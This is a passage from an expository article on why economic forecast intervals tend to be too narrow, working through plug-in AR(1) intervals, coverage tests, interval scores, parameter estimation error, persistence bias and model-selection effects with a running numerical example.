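# Why economic forecast intervals are too narrow, and how bootstrap and Bayesian methods widen them

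## What a forecast interval claims and how the claim is checked

A forecast interval is a range of values meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability. For example, an economist might give a point forecast of 0.9% for an industry's growth next quarter, with a 95% forecast interval from −0.7% to 2.5%. Firms use such intervals to decide how much stock to hold, and central banks use them to tell the public how sure they are about inflation. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, credit the Bank of England with pioneering the practice. Since 1997 the Bank has published its inflation forecasts as "fan charts", whose bands widen as the forecast looks further ahead.

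In practice, these intervals tend to be too narrow. Chris Chatfield's *Calculating Interval Forecasts* (1993) notes the problem in its abstract, and Chatfield's *Prediction Intervals* (1998) reports that more than 5% of outcomes typically fall outside analysts' 95% intervals. The usual formula accounts for the shocks that will hit the economy between now and the forecast date, but for very little else. Bootstrap and Bayesian methods widen the interval by accounting for some of the remaining uncertainty.

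The forecast origin is the date when someone makes the forecast, and the horizon is the number of periods from then to the date being forecast. Nominal coverage is the probability stated for the interval, 95% in the example above, and actual coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside it. The stated probability applies to one variable at one horizon, not to a whole path. Someone who publishes twelve monthly 95% intervals should therefore expect the chance of at least one miss to be far above 5%. If the misses were independent, it would be 46%.

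### An observation and a parameter

Some textbooks call a forecast interval a confidence interval. Chatfield avoids the name because a confidence interval usually refers to a fixed but unknown number, such as an industry's long-run average growth rate. A forecast interval refers to a quantity that is still random when the forecast is made.

A forecast interval can be much wider than the confidence interval for the same fitted value. Regression notes from McGill University give both formulas. The confidence interval has half-width $t\sqrt{\sigma^2 H}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the errors, $t$ is a multiplier set by the chosen probability, and $H$ measures how imprecisely the data determine the fitted value. The forecast interval has half-width $t\sqrt{\sigma^2(1+H)}$, where the added 1 accounts for the new observation's own error.

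In the simplest case, where the forecast is the average of $n$ independent observations, $H$ equals $1/n$. With 40 observations, $\sigma=1$ and a multiplier of 1.96, the confidence interval for the mean has a half-width of 0.31, and the forecast interval has a half-width of 1.98. With 4,000 observations, the half-widths fall to 0.03 and 1.96. The forecast interval barely narrows because it also has to allow for next quarter's shock, which more data cannot make smaller.

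The forecast interval also depends more heavily than the confidence interval on the shape of the error distribution. The confidence interval relies on an average of many errors, which in a large sample is close to normal even when the individual errors are not. The forecast interval must also account for a single future error, whose distribution does not become more normal as the sample grows. The University of Texas at Austin's *Using Statistics* makes this point about regression forecasts.

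### The plug-in interval

To turn this into a forecast for a time series, the forecaster needs a model of how one quarter leads to the next. The first-order autoregression, or AR(1), is about the simplest that has any memory:

$$y_t = \mu + \phi\,(y_{t-1}-\mu) + \varepsilon_t .$$

Here $y_t$ is growth in quarter $t$ and $\mu$ is its long-run mean. The coefficient $\phi$, which lies between −1 and 1, is the fraction of last quarter's departure from the mean that carries over into this quarter. The shocks $\varepsilon_t$ are independent and normal, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$.

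Start at the forecast origin $n$ and apply the equation $h$ times:

$$y_{n+h} = \mu+\phi^h(y_n-\mu) \;+\; \varepsilon_{n+h}+\phi\,\varepsilon_{n+h-1}+\dots+\phi^{h-1}\varepsilon_{n+1}.$$

The forecaster knows everything before the first shock, and that part is the point forecast. The remaining terms are the forecast error. Because the shocks are independent, their variances add, and the variance of the error at horizon $h$ is

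$$\sigma^2\left(1+\phi^2+\phi^4+\dots+\phi^{2(h-1)}\right).$$

The interval is then the point forecast plus or minus $z$ times the square root of this variance, where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% coverage and 1.64 for 90%. Forecasters do not know $\mu$, $\phi$ or $\sigma$, so they plug in estimates and treat them as the true values. The result is called a plug-in interval, or a Box-Jenkins interval after the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins, whose textbook spread this way of modelling time series.

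Suppose an industry has 40 quarters of growth figures, with an estimated mean of 0.5% a quarter, an estimated $\phi$ of 0.5 and a residual standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The residual variance is the sum of squared residuals divided by 40, with no deduction for the estimated coefficients. Growth in the latest quarter was 1.3%, 0.8 points above the mean. Half of that gap carries over, so the one-step forecast is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9%. The 95% half-width is 1.96 residual standard deviations, or 1.96 × 0.8 = 1.57 points.

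At four quarters, 0.5⁴, or a sixteenth, of the departure remains, and the forecast is 0.55. The variance is 0.64 × (1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.015625) = 0.85, so the standard deviation is 0.92 and the half-width is 1.81.

| Quarters ahead | Point forecast | Forecast standard deviation | 95% half-width | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.57 | −0.67 to 2.47 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 1.75 | −1.05 to 2.45 |
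| 3 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 1.80 | −1.20 to 2.40 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 1.81 | −1.26 to 2.36 |
| Far ahead | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.81 | −1.31 to 2.31 |

The interval grows by 15% between the first quarter and the fourth and barely grows after that, because a shock has nearly died out after a year. Some software and textbooks use a shortcut, multiplying the one-step variance by the horizon. Chatfield warns against this because it is correct only for a random walk, a series in which shocks never fade. Here the shortcut would give a four-quarter half-width of 3.14, which is 74% too wide if the AR(1) is right.

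### What the interval leaves out

Chatfield gives five reasons why intervals of this kind turn out too narrow. Economic data add a sixth, revision.

- The forecaster has estimated the mean, the carry-over coefficient and the size of the shocks from a sample, and the true values may be different.
- The forecaster has also picked the model by looking at the data, and growth in this industry may follow some pattern other than an AR(1).
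- The shocks may come from a lopsided or heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large errors are more common than the normal curve allows.
- The economy may change during the sample or after it, as many economic series did after the 1973 oil crisis.
- A model that uses other variables, such as an oil price, needs forecasts of those variables too, and their errors pass into the result.
- Statistical agencies revise their figures, and if the latest 1.3 later becomes 0.9, the forecast for next quarter ought to have been 0.7.

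Chatfield still preferred the plug-in formula where one exists, because the alternatives were much more complicated and the worst failures come from sudden changes in the economy that no method is likely to foresee. Chatfield advised quoting 90% or 80% intervals, which depend less on the far tails, and stating the assumptions openly. In the example, those intervals have half-widths of 1.32 and 1.03. The argument from complexity has lost most of its force since 1998, because a laptop can now re-estimate an AR(1) thousands of times in seconds, but the argument about sudden changes still applies.

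### Hits, and when the misses come

The obvious check is to calculate the hit rate, which is the share of past outcomes that fell inside their forecast intervals. The forecasts must be made without using the outcomes, because a model's errors are usually smaller on the data used to fit it than on later data.

Interval forecasts can have the correct overall hit rate and still be poor. *Evaluating Interval Forecasts* (Christoffersen, 1998) criticized most earlier work for assuming that shocks have constant variance, even where that was plainly false, and for testing only whether the overall frequency of misses was correct, a property called unconditional coverage. Conditional coverage also requires the probability of a miss to equal the stated probability in every period, given what the forecaster knew at the time. Intervals that meet this standard are narrower in calm periods and wider in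 turbulent ones, and their misses do not cluster.

Suppose a forecaster has issued forty one-quarter intervals at 90% nominal coverage and missed four times, for a hit rate of exactly 90%, but all four misses fell in consecutive quarters of one recession. The intervals would have failed for a whole year, when a firm relying on them needed them most. The interval missed in three of the four quarters that followed a miss, but in only one of the 35 that followed a hit. Christoffersen's test of independence compares how likely the record is under two separate miss rates like these with how likely it is under a single rate. The test statistic for this record is 12.2, above the 5% critical value of 3.84, so the test rejects independence.

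That critical value comes from a large-sample approximation, which is unreliable with four misses. Wallis (2001) recast the tests as ordinary contingency tables, which count how often hits and misses follow a hit, and how often they follow a miss. It also derived the tests' exact distributions in small samples.

### The probability integral transform

Counting hits also loses information, because an outcome just inside the limit counts the same as one at the centre. If the forecaster supplies a full predictive distribution, a better summary is the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability that the distribution gave to values at or below the one that occurred. In the running example, the one-step distribution is normal with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.8, so if growth turns out to be 2.0, the PIT is 0.915. An outcome lies inside the central 95% interval exactly when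 its PIT lies between 0.025 and 0.975. Other central intervals have corresponding PIT limits, so the PITs contain the hit record for every central interval.

Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, proved that if every one-step distribution is the true one, the PITs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Most of the check can therefore be done with a histogram of the PITs. Distributions that are too narrow put too many PITs near 0 and 1, distributions that are too wide put too many in the middle, and biased distributions put too many on one side. If the true forecast standard deviation in the example were 1.0 instead of 0.8, about 12% of PITs would land in the outer 5% of the range, so the 95% interval would cover about 88% of outcomes.

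A flat histogram, like a correct hit rate, can come from a forecast that ignores current conditions. Diebold and colleagues simulated 8,000 observations from a process whose volatility changes over time. They estimated the overall distribution from the first half and used it as the forecast for every period in the second half. The histogram was almost perfect, but the squared deviations of the PITs from their mean were strongly correlated from one period to the next because the forecast ignored changes in volatility. Correlation in the PITs themselves would point to a neglected pattern in the level of the series. In the running example, a forecaster who ignored the latest quarter and always quoted −1.31 to 2.31 would produce PITs with that correlation. The interval would still have 95% coverage in the long run, but it would be 15% wider than necessary.

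### The interval score

Intervals can have the right coverage and still be uninformative. A forecaster who gives an infinitely wide interval 95% of the time and an extremely narrow one the other 5% will achieve about 95% coverage. Evaluators therefore also want sharpness, meaning narrow intervals. Grob and colleagues describe the forecaster's aim as the greatest sharpness that keeps the stated probabilities accurate.

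The interval score puts both demands into a single number. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ with nominal coverage $1-\alpha$, and an outcome $x$, it is

$$(u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(\text{distance by which } x \text{ falls outside the interval}).$$

A lower score is better under the convention used in most recent work, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), though some of the literature flips the sign. At 95% coverage, the multiplier on a miss, $2/\alpha$, is 40. If growth next quarter is 2.0, the plug-in interval in the example scores its width, 3.14. If growth is 2.8, the interval misses by 0.33 and scores 16.4. An interval built with a standard deviation of 1.0 would run from −1.06 to 2.86 and score 3.92 in both cases.

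The penalty for a miss is multiplied by $2/\alpha$ so that forecasters get the best average score by reporting the limits they believe in. Raising the upper limit by a small amount $d$ adds $d$ to the width, but reduces the penalty by $(2/\alpha)d$ whenever the outcome lies above the limit. The added width equals the expected reduction in penalty when the probability of landing above the limit is $\alpha/2$, and the same holds for the lower limit. The table gives the average score for three intervals, all centred correctly, when the true forecast standard deviation is 1.0.

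| Half-width quoted | Actual coverage | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 88% | 5.14 |
| 1.96 | 95% | 4.68 |
| 3.00 | 99.7% | 6.03 |

The limits of such comparisons are disputed. *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (2018) concludes that interval forecasts, unlike full distributions, cannot readily be ranked, and that forecasters should use distributions instead. The objection is strongest when a forecaster gives an interval's total probability but not how the remaining probability is split between the two tails. Many different ranges have 95% coverage, and the interval score favours the one with 2.5% in each tail. The score is therefore a fair way to compare intervals that forecasters take from the 2.5% and 97.5% points of a distribution.

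### How little a short record can prove

All these checks need outcomes, and economic records are short. Suppose a forecaster has 40 independent forecasts with 90% nominal coverage. If the intervals are right, the number of hits follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of the hit rate is

$$\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/40} = 0.047,$$

or about 4.7 percentage points. Observed hit rates between roughly 81% and 99% are therefore unremarkable. Using exact binomial probabilities, a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the 90% claim only if there are at least nine misses or none at all. Against intervals that really cover 80% of outcomes, and so miss twice as often as advertised, the test succeeds about 41% of the time. To bring the standard error down to two points takes 225 forecasts, which is 56 years of quarterly data.

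Coverage is harder to check at longer horizons. Successive four-quarter forecasts share three of their four shocks, and in the running example their errors have a correlation of 0.49 even if the model is exactly right. Misses then come in runs, and Christoffersen's independence requirement no longer applies unchanged. Grob and colleagues use a definition that allows dependence between forecasts made less than one horizon apart. An evaluator could instead avoid the overlap by keeping every fourth forecast, but that leaves only ten out of 40, and the standard error of the coverage rate is then 9.5 percentage points.

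Tests for clustered misses need even more data. Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour (2011), in *Testing interval forecasts*, simulated daily financial returns with drifting volatility and set one-sided 95% limits from the previous 250 days, a method that produces clusters of misses. Christoffersen's joint test of frequency and independence detected the fault in 33% of the simulated samples with 250 forecasts and 52% with 1,500. Their own test, which adds up the misses in blocks and compares the totals with a binomial distribution, detected it in 40% of samples with 250 forecasts and 91% with 1,500, the latter using blocks of 100.

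An evaluator who looks at the record every quarter and runs a test whenever it seems worrying has a higher chance of a false alarm than the advertised 5%. Grob and colleagues avoid this problem with e-values. An e-value is like the payoff on a one-unit bet against the forecaster, with terms set so that the bettor cannot gain on average if the stated probabilities are right. For one-step forecasts, the evaluator reinvests the winnings each period, and if those probabilities are right, the capital has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. An evaluator who rejects the forecasts only when the capital reaches 20 can therefore check as often as they like and keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. Longer horizons need a correction because the forecast periods overlap.

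Grob and colleagues found that failures in inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland clustered in particular episodes, some of which full-sample tests missed. A histogram can look flat when a spell of forecasts that are too low is followed by a spell of forecasts that are too high. Evaluators can pool the records of many series to get a larger sample, but when one recession throws off all the forecasts together, forty industries provide much less than forty times the evidence of one.

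## Estimating the model from a short series

A plug-in interval is calculated as if the estimates were the true values, which makes it too narrow for three reasons. It leaves out the error in the estimated coefficients. The residuals understate the size of the shocks. And least squares, the usual method of fitting the model, tends to understate how long shocks last when the sample is short. For an AR(1) with 40 quarters of data, correcting the first two problems widens the one-quarter-ahead interval by about 8%. In a model with 17 coefficients per equation, a nominal 95% interval can miss the outcome more than a fifth of the time.

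### Error in the coefficients

The AR(1) is a straight line that relates each quarter's growth to the previous quarter's:

$$y_t = a + \phi\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t ,\qquad a=\mu(1-\phi).$$

Least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals, which gives the estimates $\hat a$ and $\hat\phi$. Suppose the regression has $T$ quarters to explain, the latest being $y_T$, and one earlier quarter supplies the first lagged value. The forecast for next quarter is $\hat a+\hat\phi\,y_T$, and it misses by

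$$\varepsilon_{T+1} + \left[(a-\hat a)+(\phi-\hat\phi)\,y_T\right].$$

The bracket is the gap between the true line and the fitted line at $y_T$. Next quarter's shock had no influence on the fitted line, so the two parts are independent and their variances add. The standard regression formula for the variance of the bracket then gives a total of

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{T}+\frac{(y_T-\bar y)^2}{\sum (y_{t-1}-\bar y)^2}\right),$$

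where $\bar y$ is the average of the lagged values and the sum runs over all $T$ of them. The plug-in interval keeps only the 1, for next quarter's shock. The $1/T$ reflects error in the height of the line. The last term reflects error in its slope, which matters more the further the latest quarter lies from the average.

With more predictors, the variance is $\sigma^2(1+x'(X'X)^{-1}x)$. The vector $x$ lists the predictors' values at the forecast origin, including a 1 for the intercept, and $X$ has one such row for each quarter in the sample. The term $x'(X'X)^{-1}x$ is written $H$ in the regression formulas for confidence and forecast intervals.

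In the running example, growth has a variance of about 0.64/0.75 = 0.85, so the sum of squares over 40 quarters is about 34.1. Growth in the latest quarter was 0.8 points above the mean. $H$ is therefore 1/40 + 0.64/34.1 = 0.044, which raises the forecast standard deviation by only 2%. If growth in the latest quarter had been −2.5%, three points below the mean, $H$ would be 0.29 and the standard deviation would rise by 14%. The plug-in interval has the same width in both cases, so its shortfall is greatest when the forecast starts from a deep recession or a boom.

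The regression formula is exact when the predictors are fixed in advance. In an autoregression the predictors are past values of the series, so the formula is only approximate. Helske and Nyblom (2015), in *Improved Frequentist Prediction Intervals for Autoregressive Models by Simulation*, found the approximation very good. With 30 observations and 90% nominal coverage, the regression interval for an AR(1) covered 89.4% of outcomes at $\phi=0.9$, while the standard interval covered less than 88% at every value of $\phi$ they tried.

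Further ahead, an error in $\phi$ compounds, because the forecast depends on $\phi^h$. Lütkepohl (2005), in *Estimation of Vector Autoregressive Processes*, derives a general large-sample formula for the extra variance. For an AR(1), averaged over typical starting points, it reduces to

$$\sigma^2\left[\,1+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^{2(h-1)}+\frac{1}{T}\left(h^2\phi^{2(h-1)}+\left(\frac{1-\phi^h}{1-\phi}\right)^2\right)\right].$$

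Inside the round brackets, the first term comes from the error in $\phi$ and the second from the error in the intercept. For a forecast one quarter ahead, they sum to 2, so the extra variance is $2/T$, or 5% with 40 observations. In the running example, it rises to 7% four quarters ahead. If $\phi$ were 0.9, it would rise to 27% eight quarters ahead.

When shocks fade quickly, coefficient error accounts for a smaller share of forecast variance at longer horizons. Lütkepohl fits a model of investment, income and consumption to 73 quarters of data, and allowing for coefficient error raises the variance of the investment forecast by 10% at one quarter and 6% at two. The derivation assumes for simplicity that the forecaster estimates the coefficients from a separate series with the same properties. *Properties of Predictors for Multivariate Autoregressive Models with Estimated Parameters* (Samaranayake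 and Hasza, 1988) works out the forecast error to the same order of accuracy when the forecaster uses one series both to estimate the coefficients and to forecast, and Lütkepohl credits it with proving that the approximation still holds.

### Residuals that are too small

Least squares chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared residuals in the sample, so the residuals are on average smaller than the true shocks. In a regression with $k$ coefficients and $T$ observations, the expected sum of squared residuals is $(T-k)\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the shocks, while the expected sum of squared shocks is $T\sigma^2$. If there are as many coefficients as observations, the fitted line passes through every point and all the residuals are zero, however large the shocks were.

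The remedy is to divide the sum of squared residuals by $T-k$, the degrees of freedom. In the running example the sum is 25.6. Dividing by 40 gave a standard deviation of 0.80, and dividing by 38 gives 0.82.

The new figure is still an estimate, with a standard error of about 11% of its value, so the interval will sometimes be too narrow and sometimes too wide. These errors do not cancel, because narrowing an interval excludes more outcomes than widening it by the same amount adds. Student's t distribution allows for this by having fatter tails than the normal. With 38 degrees of freedom, its multiplier for 95% coverage is 2.02 instead of 1.96.

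| Step, one quarter ahead | 95% half-width |
|---|---|
| Plug-in interval | 1.57 |
| Divide by 38 instead of 40 | 1.61 |
| Add the error in the coefficients | 1.64 |
| Use Student's t instead of the normal | 1.70 |

The corrected interval runs from −0.80 to 2.60, compared with −0.67 to 2.47 for the plug-in interval. The plug-in half-width is only 1.87 times the corrected standard deviation, and under the t distribution about 93% of outcomes fall within that distance of the center.

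Chatfield thought the t correction made little difference unless the series had fewer than about 20 observations. In this example it is the largest of the three corrections but adds only 3%. At four quarters, the three corrections raise the half-width from 1.81 to about 1.98.

### Models with many coefficients

These corrections depend on how many coefficients the data have to support. Across the rows of the sample, $x'(X'X)^{-1}x$ averages exactly $k/T$. If the forecast origin is a typical row, the variance of a one-step forecast error is therefore $\sigma^2(T+k)/T$, while the in-sample residuals have an average square of $\sigma^2(T-k)/T$. The plug-in interval uses the second where it needs the first, and so its standard deviation is too small by a factor of

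$$\sqrt{\frac{T-k}{T+k}}.$$

For the AR(1) with 40 observations, $k$ is 2 and the factor is 0.95.

Economists often use much larger models. A vector autoregression, or VAR, predicts several series from the past values of all of them. In a VAR for output, inflation, unemployment and the interest rate, with four quarterly lags of each, every equation has 4 × 4 = 16 lag coefficients and an intercept, or 17 coefficients in all. With 40 observations the factor is $\sqrt{23/57}$, or 0.64. A 95% interval would have to be 66% wider than the plug-in one to achieve its stated coverage. Dividing the sum of squared residuals by 23 instead of 40 widens the interval by 32%, adding the coefficient error widens it by a further 19%, and using a t distribution with 23 degrees of freedom adds 6%.

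The table applies the same approximation to intervals with 95% nominal coverage, one quarter ahead.

| Model | Coefficients per equation | 40 observations | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 2 | 93% | 93% | 94% | 95% |
| AR(4) | 5 | 91% | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| Four-variable VAR, four lags | 17 | 77% | 82% | 90% | 93% |

The 77% is probably too high, because least squares fitted the coefficients to the rows in the sample, and the row for the forecast origin is a new one that tends to lie further from the rest. If the rows were independent draws from a normal distribution, $H$ would average 0.77 for a new row, against 0.425 for the rows in the sample, and coverage would be about 72%. That figure is also approximate, because the rows of a VAR overlap and are not independent. Simulation of a smaller model confirms the direction of the error. With two variables, two lags and 30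 observations, Lütkepohl found that 95% intervals contained about 90.5% of outcomes without an allowance for coefficient error and about 93% with one.

Lütkepohl's textbook example is larger still, a three-variable VAR with eight lags estimated from 15 years of quarterly data. The first eight quarters serve as starting values, which leaves 52 observations to estimate 25 coefficients in each equation. Estimation error in those coefficients raises the one-step forecast variance by 48%, though Lütkepohl warns that the large-sample theory behind this figure may not hold in such a small sample.

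*Vector Autoregressive Models for Multivariate Time Series*, a textbook chapter built around the S-PLUS statistical package, splits the forecast error into future shocks and estimation error and notes that forecasters often ignore the second. The package applies Lütkepohl's correction for estimation error only if the user asks for it. Forecasters should at least check which divisor their software uses. In the VAR above, dividing by 23 would raise the estimated coverage from 77% to 89%, or from 72% to 85% on the less favorable calculation.

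Widening the interval reflects the uncertainty more accurately but doesn't make the forecast more precise. To improve precision, forecasters can estimate less from the data. Lütkepohl's survey *Vector Autoregressive Models* (2015) suggests dropping redundant lags from individual equations, and Bayesian forecasters use priors that shrink most of the coefficients towards zero.

### Underestimated persistence

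The calculations so far treat the coefficient estimates as equally likely to be too high or too low. This is wrong for $\phi$, which least squares tends to underestimate.

Part of the reason is that the forecaster has to estimate the mean from the same short sample. If growth stayed above its true mean for most of those years, the sample average will be too high as well, and a single long departure will look like ordinary movement on both sides of the average. The series then seems to return to its mean faster than it really does. The statistician Maurice Kendall showed in 1954 that the average error in $\hat\phi$ is roughly

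$$-\frac{1+3\phi}{T}.$$

Even a forecaster who knew the mean would face an average error of about $-2\phi/T$. Having to estimate it adds the other $-(1+\phi)/T$.

With $\phi=0.9$ and 40 observations, the average error is −3.7/40, or −0.09, so the estimate averages about 0.81. The effect on the plug-in variance grows with the horizon, because that variance is a sum of powers of $\phi^2$. The table gives the forecast standard deviation as a multiple of the standard deviation of the shocks.

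| Quarters ahead | With the true $\phi$ of 0.9 | With the average estimate of 0.81 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | none |
| 4 | 1.73 | 1.53 | 11% |
| 8 | 2.07 | 1.67 | 19% |
| Far ahead | 2.29 | 1.70 | 26% |

Eight quarters ahead, a nominal 95% interval would contain about 89% of outcomes, even if it were centred correctly and the forecaster knew the size of the shocks exactly.

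The bias affects the point forecast less. With an estimate of 0.81, the forecaster expects 18% of today's departure from the mean to remain after eight quarters, when the correct figure is 43%. For a typical departure, this error shifts the forecast by a little over half the standard deviation of a single shock. The shocks that arrive over those eight quarters have a combined standard deviation of more than twice a single shock's, so the total error grows by only about 4%. Ledolter's simulations in *Estimation Bias in the First-Order Autoregressive Model* (2009) also show that the bias matters little for point forecasts but makes intervals too narrow beyond the first step. A forecaster who checks only the accuracy of point forecasts could easily miss the problem.

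Ledolter compared two corrections. Kendall's correction solves the formula above for $\phi$, replacing $\hat\phi$ with $(T\hat\phi+1)/(T-3)$, which raises 0.81 back to 0.90. The other, from the statistician Maurice Quenouille, needs no formula for the bias. The forecaster estimates $\phi$ on the whole sample and again on each half. Because the bias is roughly proportional to $1/T$, it is about twice as large in the half-samples. Doubling the full-sample estimate and subtracting the average of the two half-sample estimates therefore cancels most of the bias.

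In the running example, Kendall's correction raises the estimate from 0.50 to 0.57 and widens the four-quarter interval by a further 5%. The one-quarter interval stays almost the same.

Correcting the estimate is awkward for very persistent series. With 40 observations, an estimate of 0.90 corrects to exactly 1, which is a random walk, and the eight-quarter interval becomes 37% wider. Any higher estimate corrects to a value above 1, which makes the series explosive. Forecasters then have to either cap the estimate or use a method designed for values near 1. *Bootstrap prediction intervals for autoregressive time series* (Clements and Kim, 2007) tests three such corrections inside a bootstrap, and all three performed better than the uncorrected version.

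### Exponential smoothing and state-space models

Many firms forecast sales with exponential smoothing, which has no autoregressive coefficient but has the same difficulty. Each new forecast is a weighted average of the latest observation and the previous forecast, and the weight on the observation is a smoothing parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Chatfield gives the variance of the forecast error at horizon $h$ as

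$$\sigma^2\left[1+(h-1)\alpha^2\right],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the one-step errors.

Because the formula uses the square of $\alpha$, an error in the estimate has a large effect at long horizons. If the true value is 0.3, the forecast standard deviation nine periods ahead is 1.31 times the one-step figure. An estimate of 0.1 gives a ratio of 1.04, which makes the interval 21% too narrow, and an estimate of 0.5 gives 1.73, which makes it 32% too wide. If the estimate is zero, as can happen in short samples, the interval does not widen with the horizon.

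Seasonal versions of the method need more estimates. The Holt-Winters method has a level, a growth rate and a set of seasonal factors, each with its own smoothing parameter and starting values. Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997) simulated Holt-Winters series in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models* and found that with 36 quarterly observations the plug-in interval averaged 83% of its nominal coverage.

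They also adapted the regression correction to Holt-Winters, which has no $X$ matrix because its forecasts are not a linear function of the smoothing parameters. They replaced $X$ with a matrix of derivatives, which measure how much each fitted value changes when each parameter changes slightly. This raised the 83% to 89%. Simulating from a distribution of parameter values gave 91%.

Snyder and colleagues wrote Holt-Winters as a state-space model, a broad class in which the observed series depends on unobserved quantities, such as the level and the growth rate, that drift over time. The usual algorithm for these models, the Kalman filter, accounts for uncertainty about the current level but not about the parameters that govern how fast the level drifts. A plug-in interval from a state-space model is therefore also too narrow in short samples.

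### How long a series has to be

Chatfield judged that parameter error shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ and usually matters less than choosing the wrong model or encountering an outlier. With fewer than about 50 observations, it could be non-trivial, especially for models with many parameters and at long horizons.

Plug-in intervals hold up well for small models of moderately persistent series. The AR(1) interval covers about 93% one quarter ahead with 50 observations. Helske and Nyblom report that with 100 observations and $\phi=0.5$ the plug-in interval is roughly right even ten steps ahead. *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope*, a 2016 simulation on the blog freerangestats.info, used 90 observations from a model with one autoregressive and one moving-average term. The intervals fell just short of their nominal coverage when the software was given the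 form of the model.

The threshold of 50 observations is misleading for larger models because coverage depends on the number of observations per coefficient. An AR(1) with 50 observations has 25 per coefficient. To match that, the 17-coefficient VAR would need 425 observations, or 106 years of quarterly data. The threshold is also less reliable when the series is strongly persistent. With $\phi=0.9$, bias alone makes the eight-quarter interval about 16% too narrow at 50 observations and 9% too narrow at 100.

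Helske and Nyblom fitted AR(1) models to annual growth in national output in the United Kingdom and Spain from 1962 to 2001, with 40 observations for each country, and forecast the next ten years using intervals with 90% nominal coverage. They calculated that the plug-in interval for the tenth year would cover 88% of outcomes in a series like the British one, where the estimated $\phi$ was 0.35, and 85% in a series like the Spanish one, where it was 0.65. The plug-in interval for Spanish growth in 2011 ran from −0.4% to 7.5%. Allowing for parameter error with a uniform prior widened it by 15%, to between −1.1% and 8.0%.

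Growth in 2009, during the financial crisis, fell below even the wider intervals in both countries. Helske and Nyblom would have needed intervals with about 99.2% nominal coverage for Spain and 99.8% for the United Kingdom to include that year's outcome.

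## Choosing the model from the same data

Correcting for errors in the coefficients of an AR(1) still assumes that growth follows an AR(1). Forecasters usually choose a model after trying several on the same data. They decide how many lags to include, whether to add a trend, which other predictors to use, and whether to model the series itself or its changes from one period to the next (differencing). The chosen model fits the sample better than it will fit later data, and its interval leaves out the chance that a different model was right.

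### How a search shrinks the residuals

A regression's residuals understate its errors on new data, even when the analyst chooses the predictors in advance, because the analyst uses the same data to fit the model and to check it (Efron, 1986, *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule*). The residuals understate the errors by more when the analyst picks the best-fitting of several models, which Picard and Cook (1984) called the optimism principle in *Cross-validation of regression models*.

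Suppose the forecaster in the running example has 20 candidate predictors to add to the AR(1), uncorrelated with one another and with no real connection to the industry's growth. Each will still explain a little of the variation in the sample by chance. Adding five predictors chosen in advance would cut the expected sum of squared residuals from $38\sigma^2$ to $33\sigma^2$. Trying all 20 and keeping the five that fit best would cut it to about $24\sigma^2$.

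The software counts seven coefficients, divides the sum of squared residuals by 33 and reports a shock variance of $0.73\sigma^2$. Dividing by 24 would have given the correct variance, because the search used up about 16 degrees of freedom instead of seven.

Meanwhile the forecasts get worse, because every useless coefficient adds noise and the search has kept the five largest. Together, these five add about $14\sigma^2/40$, or $0.35\sigma^2$, to the variance of the forecast error. The table uses the full regression formula and the t distribution, with $\sigma$ set to the earlier estimate of 0.82 points.

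| Model | Forecast standard deviation, reported | Forecast standard deviation, actual | 95% half-width quoted | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) alone | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.70 | 95% |
| With five useless predictors named in advance | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.81 | 95% |
| With the best five of 20 useless predictors | 0.76 | 0.97 | 1.54 | about 88% |

The model search produced a narrower interval than the AR(1)'s, but its forecast was 15% less accurate. The plug-in interval, which also ignores coefficient error and divides by 40, would contain the outcome only about 80% of the time.

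Real model searches can be much more extensive. Draper's *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (1995) describes a simulation by J. L. Adams that tested 114 ways of building a regression on data whose predictors were unrelated to the outcome. The p-value of the fit, the probability of getting a fit at least that good by chance, should have averaged 0.5. It averaged less than 0.01 for every strategy that selected variables by either of two standard automatic methods.

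One remedy is to choose the model on one part of the data and measure its errors on the rest. Faraway, in *Data Splitting Strategies for Reducing the Effect of Model Selection on Inference*, compared several ways of doing this for regressions and found that none did better than using all the data for both steps. Splitting leaves less data for choosing and fitting the model, which makes the forecasts worse, and 40 quarters is already a small sample.

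### Models that are too simple and too rich

A model can also be too simple, in which case its residuals contain the pattern it misses as well as the shocks. Its one-step interval may then be wide enough, or wider than a better model would need. A model that is too rich fits some of the shocks as if they were pattern, so its residuals understate the shocks and its interval may be too narrow.

Faraway and Chatfield give examples of both in *Time series forecasting with neural networks*. They fitted models to monthly totals of international airline passengers for 1949–1959 and forecast each month of 1960 one month ahead. Most of the models were neural networks, here flexible non-linear regressions on past values of the series. The errors below are in thousands of passengers, and the last column gives the coverage they imply for a 95% interval if the errors are normally distributed.

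| Model | Coefficients | Residual standard deviation, 1949–1959 | Typical forecast error, 1960 | Implied coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network on the last 4 months | 13 | 24.5 | 29.3 | 90% |
| Network on lags of 1, 2 and 12 months | 11 | 14.1 | 15.5 | 92% |
| Network on lags of 1, 12 and 13 months | 6 | 10.2 | 20.4 | 67% |
| Network on the last 13 months | 61 | 6.7 | 30.6 | 33% |
| Standard Box-Jenkins model | 2 | 9.5 | 19.0 | 67% |

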